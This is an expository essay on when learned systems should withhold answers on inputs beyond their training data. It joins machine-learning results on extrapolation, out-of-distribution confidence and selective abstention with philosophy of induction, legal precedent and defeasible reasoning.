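# When a Learned System Should Withhold Extrapolation Beyond Its Training

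## What it means to go beyond training, and what a system can do instead

A learned system, such as an image classifier, a medical risk score or a language model, is a computer program that takes its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. It returns an output for any input, even one unlike any of its examples, and the output looks much the same either way. Extrapolation means applying a learned pattern to these unfamiliar inputs. The extrapolated answer is sometimes right, but when it is too likely to be wrong, or when nothing in the examples supports it, the system would do better to withhold, which means giving no answer, stopping, or asking.

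### Fitting a model to examples

Designers first choose a hypothesis class, the set of rules from which the learner may pick. It might contain all straight lines, or every function that a neural network of a given shape can compute as its internal numbers, the weights, vary. They also choose a loss, which scores how bad an output is given the correct answer. The goal, as Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, write it, is to find the predictor *f* in the class with the smallest risk:

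R(f) = E ℓ(f(X), Y)

Here ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over all the pairs of input X and correct answer Y that could occur. Nobody can compute that average because nobody knows the probability distribution of the pairs. The learner therefore minimises the average loss over the examples it has, usually by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps in directions that lower the loss.

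The training distribution is the distribution that produced the examples. Its support is, loosely, the region of inputs to which it gives any probability. A low loss on the examples is good evidence about new inputs from the same distribution. Outside the support, only the hypothesis class and the biases of the training procedure constrain *f*. For this reason, *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation as prediction outside the support and measures the error there separately.

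The predictor always gives an output because its arithmetic works on any numbers of the right format. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a formula that turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. A network with one output for cats and one for dogs will therefore divide the full probability between cat and dog, even if the picture shows a teapot. This assumes that no classes exist except those in the training data, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the closed set assumption.

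### Straight lines past the edge of the data

Suppose a network learns the curve x² from samples between −3 and 3. Its units are ReLUs, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A network of these units can only compute straight pieces joined at kinks, and training puts the kinks where the curve bends. The training data gives no reason for another kink past the last sample, so the last piece continues indefinitely. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) work through this case in *Exactness at Inference*. The curve has a slope of about 6 near x = 3, so the network continues roughly as 6x − 9. This gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and about 1,200 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. They also trained a network of GELU units, a smooth variant of the ReLU that is standard in language models, and it returned about 1,100 at x = 200.

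Xu and colleagues proved that the output of a two-layer ReLU network of infinite width approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin, at a rate proportional to one over the distance. In their experiments, ordinary networks became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training data, where a linear fit explained over 99% of the variation in the outputs. These networks extrapolated poorly on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets, but well on linear targets when the training examples covered every direction. The absolute value |x| consists of two straight pieces, and Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network whose samples include the corner extends it with essentially no error. The straight continuation is therefore a guess that is right when the target is also straight outside the data, and the output alone does not show whether it is.

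Classifiers also have a problem with confidence, which here means the largest softmax probability. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU classifier's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. This happens because every class score is linear on the outermost piece, so the top score's lead over the others grows in proportion to the distance, and the softmax turns a large lead into near-certainty.

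The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. But Hein and colleagues found that a network can also be overconfident on images. They trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and its average confidence was 94.9% on new photographs of the same kind. On pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, its average confidence was still 80.0%. They also scaled up random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixel values back into the legal range. The network still gave 99.9% of the resulting images a confidence above 95%.

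Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, dispute that overconfidence is the usual pattern. Across eight datasets with high-dimensional inputs, they found that predictions drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. They attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, which leaves the network's fixed offsets to determine the output. They also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors.

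I do not see a contradiction between these results.

 

The drop from 0.949 to 0.800 on house numbers is in the direction Kang and colleagues describe, but it is still far from 0.1, the value for an even split over ten classes. A drop of that size can help a detector, but it does not make the network's own output cautious enough to rely on. Rocha and colleagues add that a plausible constant may be a more dangerous failure than a line that runs off the chart, because it arouses less suspicion.

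### Three senses of "beyond training"

The input x = 200 is unambiguously beyond training. It is outside the range of the samples, it has zero probability under the training distribution, and the samples alone do not determine the answer. In more complex problems, an input can meet some of these conditions but not others.

In one dimension, the range of the data is an interval. The usual counterpart in many dimensions is the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the training points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that the hull is a poor test for extrapolation in high dimensions. It cites a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull as *d* grows, unless the number of training points exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. For 100 dimensions that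 is roughly 11 trillion points, and a CIFAR photograph has 3,072 dimensions.

Because real images are not evenly spread, the study also tested small random subsets of the 512 features that a trained network computes from each ImageNet photograph. With 10 features, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of a million training images. That fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. Networks still classify many test images outside the hull correctly. A system that withheld whenever an input left the hull would withhold on nearly everything, including most of what it gets right.

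Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that most test samples lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks. But he also found that hull membership is the wrong criterion, because closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these views. Natural data may lie near a curved surface of far fewer dimensions, and a new image can sit between its neighbours on that surface while lying outside the hull. Being inside the hull doesn't guarantee nearby training examples either. If the samples run from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3, zero is inside the hull but in a gap with no examples.

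Improbability under the training distribution is a better trigger for withholding a prediction, because it comes in degrees and can reveal gaps in the training data. Engineers call data out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different probability distribution than the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the domain its designers planned for. The detector may fail on a rare European sign even though it is within that domain, because few training images contain it. Novelty scores are meant to measure this kind of unfamiliarity.

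A network can still answer an improbable input correctly, as the |x| network shows. According to *Into the danger zone* (2026), trained networks in scientific computing often generalise much further from their training distribution than pessimistic guarantees imply, and the safe distance depends on how smooth the target function is.

In the remaining sense, a system goes beyond its training when the data don't determine the answer. This happens when two rules in the hypothesis class both fit every training example but disagree about the new input. (The rules that fit all the examples form the version space.) Xu and colleagues mention an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the sand fit that collection equally well, but they would label a picture of a camel in a meadow differently. This can happen even if camels and meadows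 are both common in the data.

An input can also be far from the training data and still have an answer that the data determine. Rocha and colleagues tested a wave pattern that depends on the distance from a centre. Once a model had recovered the exact rule, the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries. Scores based on distance from the data marked those same queries as the most uncertain, so a system relying on them would have withheld answers that the data determined. This result depends on having the right hypothesis class. With a wider class, the same examples determine fewer answers, and with a wrong one, they can appear to determine a false answer. Whether the data determine the answer is the criterion closest to the real reason for withholding, but it is hard to check, so many practical systems use improbability instead.

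### When the inputs change and when the answers do

Two kinds of change cause many of the problems that appear after a system is deployed. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes between training and use, while the relationship between inputs and correct answers, P(y | x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian."

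*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines semantic shift as the appearance of inputs whose correct label was not among those learned. A fox shown to the cat-and-dog classifier is an example. Hodge and colleagues use the term more broadly to include changes in what a label means. The fox gives the classifier a stronger reason to withhold than a cat or dog at night, which a robust enough model may still label correctly, because both available labels are wrong for the fox and choosing better between them doesn't help.

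### What a system can do instead

The alternatives to answering differ in what happens next:

- **Abstain.** The system gives no answer to the input. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical model that makes no prediction for patients younger than those in its training data.
- **Ask.** It requests the missing information or an instruction and then carries on, as when a chatbot asks which of two people with the same name the user means.
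- **Defer.** It passes the case to a person or another system, whose judgement then replaces its own.
- **Stop.** It halts partway through a task. This is only as safe as the place where it halts, and a driverless car cannot simply stop in a motorway lane.
- **Fall back.** It takes a safe action in place of the attempted one, such as pulling over, or undoing its changes and reporting failure.

In the simplest design, a second function decides whether to release the predictor's answer, usually by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. A false abstention is a case where the system withheld an answer even though it would have been right or had enough information to settle the question.

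Take 100 invented cases, of which the predictor would get 84 right if it answered them all, and apply two thresholds:

| | No threshold | Moderate threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 84 | 72 | 49 |
| Answered wrongly | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Withheld, would have been wrong | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| Withheld, would have been right | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Selective risk | 16% | 10% | 2% |

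The moderate threshold prevents 8 errors but causes 12 false abstentions. The strict threshold prevents 7 more errors but causes 23 more false abstentions. It would look like a clear improvement if we measured only selective risk.

The last of the four counts is hard to obtain outside invented examples, because when a system abstains, evaluators don't see the answer it would have given. Evaluators of language models therefore often use a wider count. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines the false abstention rate as the share of answerable questions on which the model abstained, whether or not it would have answered them correctly.

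A system can thus fail by answering wrongly or by withholding needlessly, and the same system can often do both. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent language models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an explicit option to abstain. When the correct answer was listed, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0.0% to 63.0%. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, making abstention the only right choice, abstention rose by an average of only 5.05 percentage points. Some abstentions in the first condition may have been prudent, since a model unsure of the science has reason to abstain even when the correct answer is listed. Still, the models' general readiness to abstain varied far more than their response to the missing answer.

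Comparing such systems by a single score hides a choice about how much credit to give an abstention. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer. The hallucination rate counts only false answers, so an abstention scores the same as a correct answer. Subtracting the hallucination rate from accuracy places an abstention halfway between a correct answer and a false one.

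## What past cases support, and what a counterinstance takes away

Scoring abstentions requires a view about which answers the system's past cases supported. Philosophers call inference from past cases to a new one induction, and they were arguing about how past cases support such a conclusion long before anyone built a learned system.

### Why a regular past is not enough

Every loaf of a familiar kind that we have eaten has nourished us, and we expect the next one to nourish us too. In 1739 David Hume asked what reasoning leads us from the past loaves to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out his argument as a dilemma. The inference appears to rely on a uniformity principle, which says that cases we have not observed resemble those we have. We cannot prove this principle by pure reasoning, as we prove theorems in geometry, because such proofs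 establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and a poisonous loaf involves no contradiction. Nor can we argue from experience that the principle will go on holding because it has held so far, since that argument assumes the principle. Hume recognised no other kind of reasoning, so he concluded that we make the inference out of habit. Scholars still dispute whether he thought this left the inference unjustified, though he suggested that relying on habit might lead to fewer mistakes here than slow, deliberate reasoning would.

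In the chapter *On Induction* of *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell (1912) illustrated the problem with a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and at last wrings its neck. He also stated a principle that would justify our expectations if it were true. The more often A has come with B, and never without it, the more probable it is that the next A will come with B, and enough cases bring the probability close to certainty. This probability is relative to the data a person has. Someone who had seen a great many white swans, and no others, could soundly infer that all swans were probably white. Later finding a black one would not show that the inference was mistaken. Someone who also knew how much colour varies within animal species would have had reason for caution from the start.

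The chicken's case is similar. Going by past feedings alone, it had the most reason to expect food on the morning it died. A longer record of feedings would not have helped it, but knowing why farmers keep chickens would have.

Russell's principle also leaves open what counts as the same sort of thing. Nelson Goodman illustrated this difficulty in the 1940s and 1950s with an invented word, "grue". An emerald is grue if someone examines it before some future time T and it is green, or if nobody examines it before T and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the past is equally regular under either description. But if we project "green", we expect an emerald first examined after T to be green, and if we project "grue", we expect it to be blue.

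Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we take as basic, so we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition does. Suppose a language's basic words are "grue" and "bleen", which is "grue" with the colours swapped. Its speakers would have to define "green" as grue if examined before T and bleen otherwise, so their definition of "green" would mention a time.

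Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. When two generalisations fit the evidence equally well but conflict about new cases, we should project the one whose predicates people have projected more often in the past. People have often projected "green" and never "grue". A new scientific term can inherit some entrenchment from related terms, so the rule does not exclude all new predicates. The rule describes our practice fairly well, but it gives no reason to expect that the predicates we have projected most often will be the ones that hold of new emeralds. The image collection whose camels all stood in deserts poses the same problem without invented words, since "has a camel's shape" and "has sand in it" are both ordinary predicates.

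### Bismuth and wax

John Stuart Mill noticed in the nineteenth century that the number of instances is a poor guide to the strength of an induction, since one instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion and thousands without an exception sometimes count for little. He wrote that whoever can explain this "knows more of the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients".

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Chemistry textbooks rely on inferences like the first, drawn from a few measured samples, but nobody should trust the second. Both have the form "some A are B, therefore all A are B", so the form cannot explain the difference. Norton argues that requiring the As to belong to a uniform class would not solve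 the problem, because nobody can say what "uniform" means in general without mentioning particular facts or reasoning in a circle.

Norton's solution is to justify each induction by a fact about its subject matter, which he calls the induction's material postulate. Samples of one element generally agree in their physical properties, so we can generalize from a few pieces of bismuth to all of them. No such fact exists for wax, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Since these facts hold only in particular domains, Norton concludes that "all induction is local". They can also have exceptions. Sulphur, for instance, has several solid forms with different melting points. On this view, the answer to Goodman also comes from chemistry. Traces of metal in the crystal make emeralds green, and nothing we know about those metals involves the time T.

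The theory also implies a way to reduce the risk in an induction. Analyzing what a factory's candles are made of adds far more to our knowledge of wax than examining the thousandth candle does.

The obvious objection is that we learned the licensing facts by induction too. Chemists know that elements are uniform because they measured many samples of many elements, and that inference also needed a licence. The philosopher Elliott Sober saw that local assumptions turn Hume's circle into a regress, in which every induction depends on an earlier one. Skeels's *A Tale of Two Nortons* explains that the material theory is meant to stop this regress because facts license inductions and, unlike beliefs or uses of rules, don't need justification. Norton's later work adds that tracing the licences backwards is an ordinary exploration of how the facts of science support one another, and never requires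 a self-justifying universal principle.

Norton holds that a material postulate justifies an induction whether or not the scientist is aware of it, just as someone can make a valid deduction without knowing the name of the rule. That may explain why the chemists' inference was good. But a person or machine deciding whether to rely on an inference needs some evidence that the inference is justified, and an unknown fact provides none. The philosopher Marc Lange used historical cases in which scientists drew inductions with hardly any theory of the domain to raise a related difficulty.

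### What "no free lunch" does and does not imply

Computer scientists reached a mathematical version of Hume's problem in the 1990s, when David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved what are now called the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with an example about oatmeal. Every morning for three days, you predict whether your oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on the previous days. There are eight possible histories, such as tasty-tasty-not. A learning algorithm is any rule for making each prediction from the days so far, and there are 128 such rules.

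Each of the 128 algorithms predicts perfectly in exactly one of the eight histories. It makes one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and gets every day wrong in the last. If all eight histories are equally probable, every algorithm has an expected error rate of 1/2, so a rule that predicts tomorrow will be like today does no better than one that predicts the opposite.

The same happens with classification. Suppose three yes-or-no features describe a bowl, which gives eight possible bowls, and you have tasted six of them. The other two could turn out in four ways. Whatever your algorithm predicts, it is right about both bowls in one of these cases, right about exactly one bowl in two cases, and wrong about both in one case.

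Wolpert concluded from such results that all learning algorithms are equivalent when averaged over all situations. If so, cross-validation, the standard way to choose between models by their performance on held-out data, would have no more formal justification than choosing the model that performs worst. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he still maintained that we have no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to that of another who selects hypotheses differently.

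The weak point is the averaging, because treating all histories as equally probable assumes that past oatmeal carries no information about future oatmeal. Learning is impossible under that assumption, so it is unsurprising that no algorithm learns. Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers another weighting must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify his own, and that it isn't clear what a probability over all possible learning situations would mean.

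They keep a weaker result that needs no weighting. Any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some patterns over others, which determines where it succeeds.

Even so, some methods are less arbitrary than others. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, where the model is a hypothesis class or a prior probability that states the user's assumptions. Learning theorists can then prove that the algorithm does well relative to the model. For instance, there is such a guarantee for minimising the error on the training examples, but not for maximising it. The model plays much the same part as Norton's licensing fact, although Norton himself rejects general inductive schemas. In both accounts the past supports a conclusion only together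 with an assumption about the domain, so a system can follow its algorithm perfectly and still give a confident answer based on a false assumption.

### What one failure refutes

How much a counterinstance weakens a claim depends on what the claim says. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white" but makes almost no difference to "99% of swans are white". If the black swan is found in Australia, it doesn't affect "European swans are white", and it suggests that "all swans are white" was true only of Europe.

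Karl Popper built his philosophy of science on universal claims. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but a single black swan deductively refutes the claim. He proposed that scientists put forward bold universal theories and try to refute them. *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction* states the standard verdict that the falsificationist deals with Hume's problem by doing away with induction altogether.

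Popper required a reproducible effect before scientists count a theory as falsified, because an isolated odd observation could be a mistake. He also saw that no finite run of results strictly contradicts a statistical claim, so scientists need a convention about which results are too improbable to accept. He objected to rescuing a theory with an extra assumption unless the assumption made the theory easier to test.

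The main problem with Popper's view arises when someone has to act. An engineer who relies on a well-tested theory expects it to hold for the next bridge. Popper's rejection of induction implies that surviving past tests gives no reason at all to expect this, so it is hard to see why the engineer should prefer the tested theory to an untested one. Popper replied that no choice could be more rational than choosing the best-tested theory, but critics such as Wesley Salmon thought he had either relied on induction without acknowledging it or left the preference unexplained.

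Most of what people know about the world is not a universal claim. "Birds fly" is true even though penguins don't fly. Linguists call such sentences generics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* reports an argument by Nicholas Asher and Francis Jeffry Pelletier that "birds fly" could stay true even if a freak accident had left only flightless birds alive. Some philosophers think many laws of nature are similar. David Armstrong distinguished iron laws, which have no exceptions, from "oaken" laws, which hold only when nothing interferes. Nobody could list all the possible interferences in advance, because there are many that nobody has met or imagined.

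If "birds fly" remains true despite every flightless bird, it doesn't tell us which birds to expect to be flightless. An inference from it to a particular bird is provisional. We may learn that the bird is a penguin, which is a reason to think it can't fly, or find some reason to doubt that the generalisation applies to it.

Russell hoped for laws that explain both a rule and its exceptions. "Unsupported bodies in air fall" has exceptions, such as balloons, but the laws of motion and gravitation explain both why most bodies fall and why balloons rise. Someone who knows these laws can predict which bodies will be exceptions. Where science has found such a law, a counterinstance to the old rule is a consequence of the new law. Without one, we have to decide how much of the old rule to give up when we find a counterinstance.

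### Retreating to a safe domain

Imre Lakatos studied that decision in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue of the 1960s set in an imaginary classroom. The pupils discuss a formula of Leonhard Euler's about solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The pupils then encounter solids for which the formula fails. One pupil gives up the conjecture. Another redefines "polyhedron" to exclude these solids, which Lakatos called monster-barring. A third reinterprets a counterexample so that it fits the formula. A fourth accepts the solids as exceptions and restricts the conjecture to a domain that seems safe, the convex solids, which have no dents or holes.

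The teacher has a proof, due to Augustin-Louis Cauchy, that offers another way to respond to counterexamples. Cauchy treats the surface as rubber, removes one face and stretches the rest flat. He then divides the flat faces into triangles by drawing diagonals. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same. Next he removes the triangles one by one from the outside, which also leaves the total unchanged, until a single triangle remains. Its total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the missing face makes it 2. Given a counterexample, one can look for the step that fails and make that step a condition of the theorem.

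| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F | Convex? | Stretches flat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | yes | yes |
| L-shaped block | 12 | 18 | 8 | 2 | no | yes |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | no | no |
| Cube with a cubic cavity inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | no | no |
| Small cube standing in the middle of a larger cube's top | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | no | yes |

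The retreat to convex solids excludes all three failures, but it also excludes the L-shaped block, for which the formula holds. For a learned system, this would be a false abstention. Lakatos's teacher complains that a pupil who withdraws without understanding the failure may withdraw much too far. The pupil may also not withdraw far enough, because a list of past exceptions does not guarantee that the next one lies outside the chosen boundary.

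A more exact response is to require that the solid can be stretched flat. This excludes the picture frame and the hollow cube and keeps the block, but it also lets in the small cube standing on a larger one. For that solid, the proof fails at a later step, because the exposed part of the larger cube's top is a ring, and the first line drawn from a ring's inner edge to its outer edge doesn't divide it in two. The theorem therefore also needs the condition that no face has a hole in it. Each counterexample thus points to a particular assumption, provided that someone can explain why the formula works when it does.

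Outside mathematics, we rarely have a proof to inspect. Without one, the best option for a while may be to restrict the system to the region where it has not yet failed, though it will then refuse many cases it could have handled.

### Two hundred successes and one failure

Suppose a pump has started on 200 mornings and failed on one, the only morning below freezing. How likely is it to start tomorrow?

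Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a formula for such questions, the rule of succession. Treat each start as an independent event with the same unknown chance of success, and begin by regarding every value of that chance, from 0 to 1, as equally probable. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The table applies it to the pump.

| Cases counted | Successes | Failures | Probability that the next start succeeds |
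|---|---|---|---|
| All mornings, before the failure | 200 | 0 | 201/202, about 99.5% |
| All mornings, after the failure | 200 | 1 | 201/203, about 99.0% |
| Freezing mornings only | 0 | 1 | 1/3, about 33% |
| All other mornings | 200 | 0 | 201/202, about 99.5% |

The pump's failure hardly matters if we count all mornings together, but if we count the freezing ones separately, it suggests the pump is unreliable in frost and leaves our prediction for other mornings unchanged.

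Most of the fall in the estimate for freezing mornings comes from counting them separately. Had we done so before the failure, we would have had no cases to count, and the rule would have given 1/2. The one observed failure lowers this to 1/3. The 200 successes supported predicting a start in frost only on the assumption that frost makes no difference.

The rule also shows how a universal claim differs from a claim about the next case. After 200 successes and no failures, the probability that the next *m* starts all succeed is 201/(201 + *m*). That is 99.5% for one start and one half for the next 201. It falls towards zero as *m* grows, so on Laplace's assumptions no record of success gives "this pump always starts" a probability above zero. Russell had expected the general law to approach certainty as well, but that requires assuming from the outset that the law has some probability of being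 true.

How seriously should we take the figure of 1/3? The Stanford entry on induction gives a more general formula from Rudolf Carnap, in which *t* is the number of possible outcomes and *k* is a positive number that controls how slowly experience changes the estimate:

(s + k) / (n + kt)

Laplace's rule is the case with t = 2 and k = 1. If we set k to 10, the probability of a start in frost is 10/21, or 48%. If we set it to 0.1, the probability is about 8%. For all mornings together, the same two values give 95% and 99.5%. The result also depends on how we count outcomes. If we distinguish two kinds of failure, such as a seized motor and a blown fuse, t becomes 3 and Laplace's 1/3 becomes 1/4. With a single case, the probability mostly reflects the assumptions, and it shows only that the record contains very little evidence about frost.

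The hardest question is why we should split on frost rather than on something else. The operator may have worn a red coat that morning and no other. If we split on the coat, the same arithmetic gives 1/3 for mornings with the coat and 201/202 for the rest.

A statistical comparison doesn't separate the two either. With one shared chance of success, the probability of this exact record is 1/(201 × 202). If freezing mornings have a separate chance, it is 1/201 × 1/2, which is 101 times as large. Splitting on the red coat, or on any other feature unique to that morning, gives the same factor of 101. That factor would be strong evidence for splitting on frost if someone had named frost beforehand as the one thing to watch, but any case has some unique feature if we look long enough. Someone who split on all such features would put every morning in its own class, predict 1/2 each time, and never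 learn anything about the pump.

In probability theory, pooling all mornings assumes they are exchangeable, meaning their order doesn't affect the probability of the record. Splitting them into groups assumes only partial exchangeability, meaning order doesn't matter within each group. The mathematics gives the consequences of either assumption but doesn't determine which one is right.

For the pump the choice is easy because we know some physics. Water expands when it freezes and can block or crack a pump, and we know of no way a red coat could do either. This is a licensing fact in Norton's sense, and here it licenses treating freezing mornings separately. When no such fact is available, an experiment can often provide one. We could start the pump on a freezing morning without the coat, and on a warm morning with it. Features that the failure shares with many successes are easier to judge.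 If 50 of the successes and the failure happened on a Monday, Laplace's rule gives a 51/53 probability of success on a Monday, about 96%, so the case for treating Mondays separately is weak.

Until someone runs the experiment, a system that knows nothing about ice or coats has reason to be careful with both, and its own record gives it no reason to prefer either.

### When earlier decisions force a result

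Common-law courts have to make this kind of choice all the time. A later court must either follow a binding precedent or distinguish it by pointing out a relevant difference in the new case. If any difference were enough, precedents would not bind anyone. Grant Lamond argued in *Do precedents create rules?* that a precedent is best understood as a decision on the balance of reasons in its own case, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. John Horty formalized this view as the reason model, which he covers at book length in *The Logic of Precedent* (2025).

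*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) defines a factor as a legally relevant fact that favours one side, and a case as the factors present, the reason on which the court relied, and the outcome. The reason is a set of factors that were present and favoured the winner. By deciding as it did, the court ranked that reason above every set of factors that the losing side had in the same case. Any larger set of factors for the winning side that includes the court's reason also ranks above those sets.

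A collection of cases is inconsistent if it ranks one reason above another and also ranks the second above the first. A new decision is permissible if adding it to a consistent collection leaves the collection consistent. An outcome is required if no permissible decision reaches the opposite outcome.

In Mullins's example, an airline refused to let a passenger bring a pet crocodile on board. The crocodile was in a cage or on a leash, which favoured the passenger, but it posed a safety risk, which favoured the airline. The court found for the airline because of the risk, and so ranked the risk above the restraint.

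Suppose the next passenger also brings a dangerous animal in a cage, and the cage is the only factor in the passenger's favor. The airline must win, because the passenger could win only if restraint ranked above risk. The airline would still win if the passenger had also failed to warn it, because adding a factor in the winning side's favor doesn't change the result.

Suppose the animal is an assistance dog, on a leash, that also poses some risk. The court cannot find for the passenger because of the leash. It may do so because the dog is an assistance animal, since that factor was absent from the crocodile case and nobody has yet ranked it against risk. It may also follow the precedent and find for the airline. Either decision adds a new ranking that binds later courts. According to Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, this is how many courts gradually build a shared ordering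 of reasons without anyone setting the whole of it.

The case of a caged, harmless parrot whose owner gave no notice is also open. The court decided the crocodile case on risk, and the parrot poses none, so that precedent doesn't apply. No earlier court has weighed restraint against lack of notice, so either side may win.

The model thus limits splitting. A court can depart from a precedent only by relying on at least one factor that favours the other side and was missing from the earlier facts. The colour of the owner's coat can't justify a departure, because it isn't a factor. But the list of factors, and the side each one favours, must come from outside the model, much as Norton's inductions depend on facts and learning algorithms depend on a model.

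A more cautious way to read precedents, which Mullins calls the result model, leaves out the court's stated reason. A past case forces a result only if the new facts are at least as strong for the side that won, meaning that every factor that favoured the winner is present again and no new factor favours the loser. Suppose a court has decided for the passenger with the leashed assistance dog because it was an assistance animal, and the next assistance dog is equally risky but has no leash. Under the reason model this passenger must win too, since the court ranked assistance above risk, but under the result model the question is open because the leash is missing.

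Courts sometimes move from the first reading to the second by reinterpreting the precedent. A later court could say that the dog case really depended on assistance and the leash together. This resembles a manoeuvre Lakatos described, in which a claim is restricted to a smaller domain after an unwelcome case appears. Mullins proves that if courts may do this without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model, and the reasons courts give no longer constrain anyone. He defends the reason model by classing such reinterpretation as a limited form of overruling, which needs a stronger justification than distinguishing does.

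In the dog case, a court can avoid the problem by counting "no leash" as a new factor for the airline and distinguishing the precedent in the ordinary way. Mullins shows that this doesn't work everywhere. In a trade secrets dispute, the absence of bribery does not count in the defendant's favour, even though bribery of the plaintiff's employee counts against the defendant. A court may also have no information about whether the dog was on a leash. Treating missing information as proof that it wasn't relies on what logicians call the closed-world assumption, and whether that assumption is safe has to be settled separately for each factor.

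## How a reason for doubt blocks an inference

Everyday reasoning also depends on assumptions about missing information. When we infer from "birds fly" that a bird named Tweety flies, we assume that no fact we're missing makes Tweety an exception. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible because further information can remove the support that the premises give the conclusion.

In deduction, by contrast, if Tweety is a penguin and all penguins are birds, then Tweety is a bird, whatever else we find out. Logicians call deduction monotonic because adding premises never removes a conclusion, and defeasible reasoning nonmonotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea of defeasible reasoning to Aristotle, who observed that the generalisations of practical life hold only for the most part. It also credits the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who pointed out in 1949 that an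 agreement can meet the standard definition of a contract and still not be one because of exceptional circumstances.

### Rebutting and undercutting

In *Justification and Defeat*, the philosopher John Pollock (1994) starts from prima facie reasons, which create a presumption in favour of a conclusion. For example, if a wall looks red, that is a prima facie reason to believe that it is red. A defeater is a further piece of information that, when added to the reason, stops it from supporting the conclusion.

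If the painter tells us that the wall is white, we have a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. If we learn instead that red lamps are lighting the wall, and that such lamps can make things look red when they are not, we can no longer assume that the wall wouldn't look red unless it were red. We still have no evidence that it is some other colour, since red walls look red under red lamps too. Pollock calls this kind of information an undercutting defeater. He writes P ⊗ Q for "P does not guarantee Q", and any reason to believe P ⊗ Q undercuts the inference from P to Q.

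One piece of information can both count against a conclusion and weaken the evidence for it. Moretti and Piazza, in *Defeaters in current epistemology*, report a suggestion by the philosopher James Pryor. If the painter convinces us that the wall is white, we have to explain why it looks red, and the best explanation may be that its look is a poor guide here. The red lamps, by contrast, don't support the claim that the wall is white.

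Defeaters can have defeaters of their own. Pollock represents a person's reasoning as a network of steps and gives rules for deciding which steps stand. A step stands if every step it rests on stands and every defeater of it has fallen. It falls if a step it rests on has fallen, or if one of its defeaters stands. Here is how the rules apply if we hear about the lamps from a foreman:

| What we have learned so far | "Red lamps light this wall" | "This wall is red" |
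|---|---|---|
| The wall looks red | no reason to believe it | stands |
| The foreman says that red lamps light it | stands | falls |
| The foreman was describing a different room | falls | stands again |

The last row removes the obstacle without adding a second reason to think the wall is red, so the original reason supports the conclusion as before.

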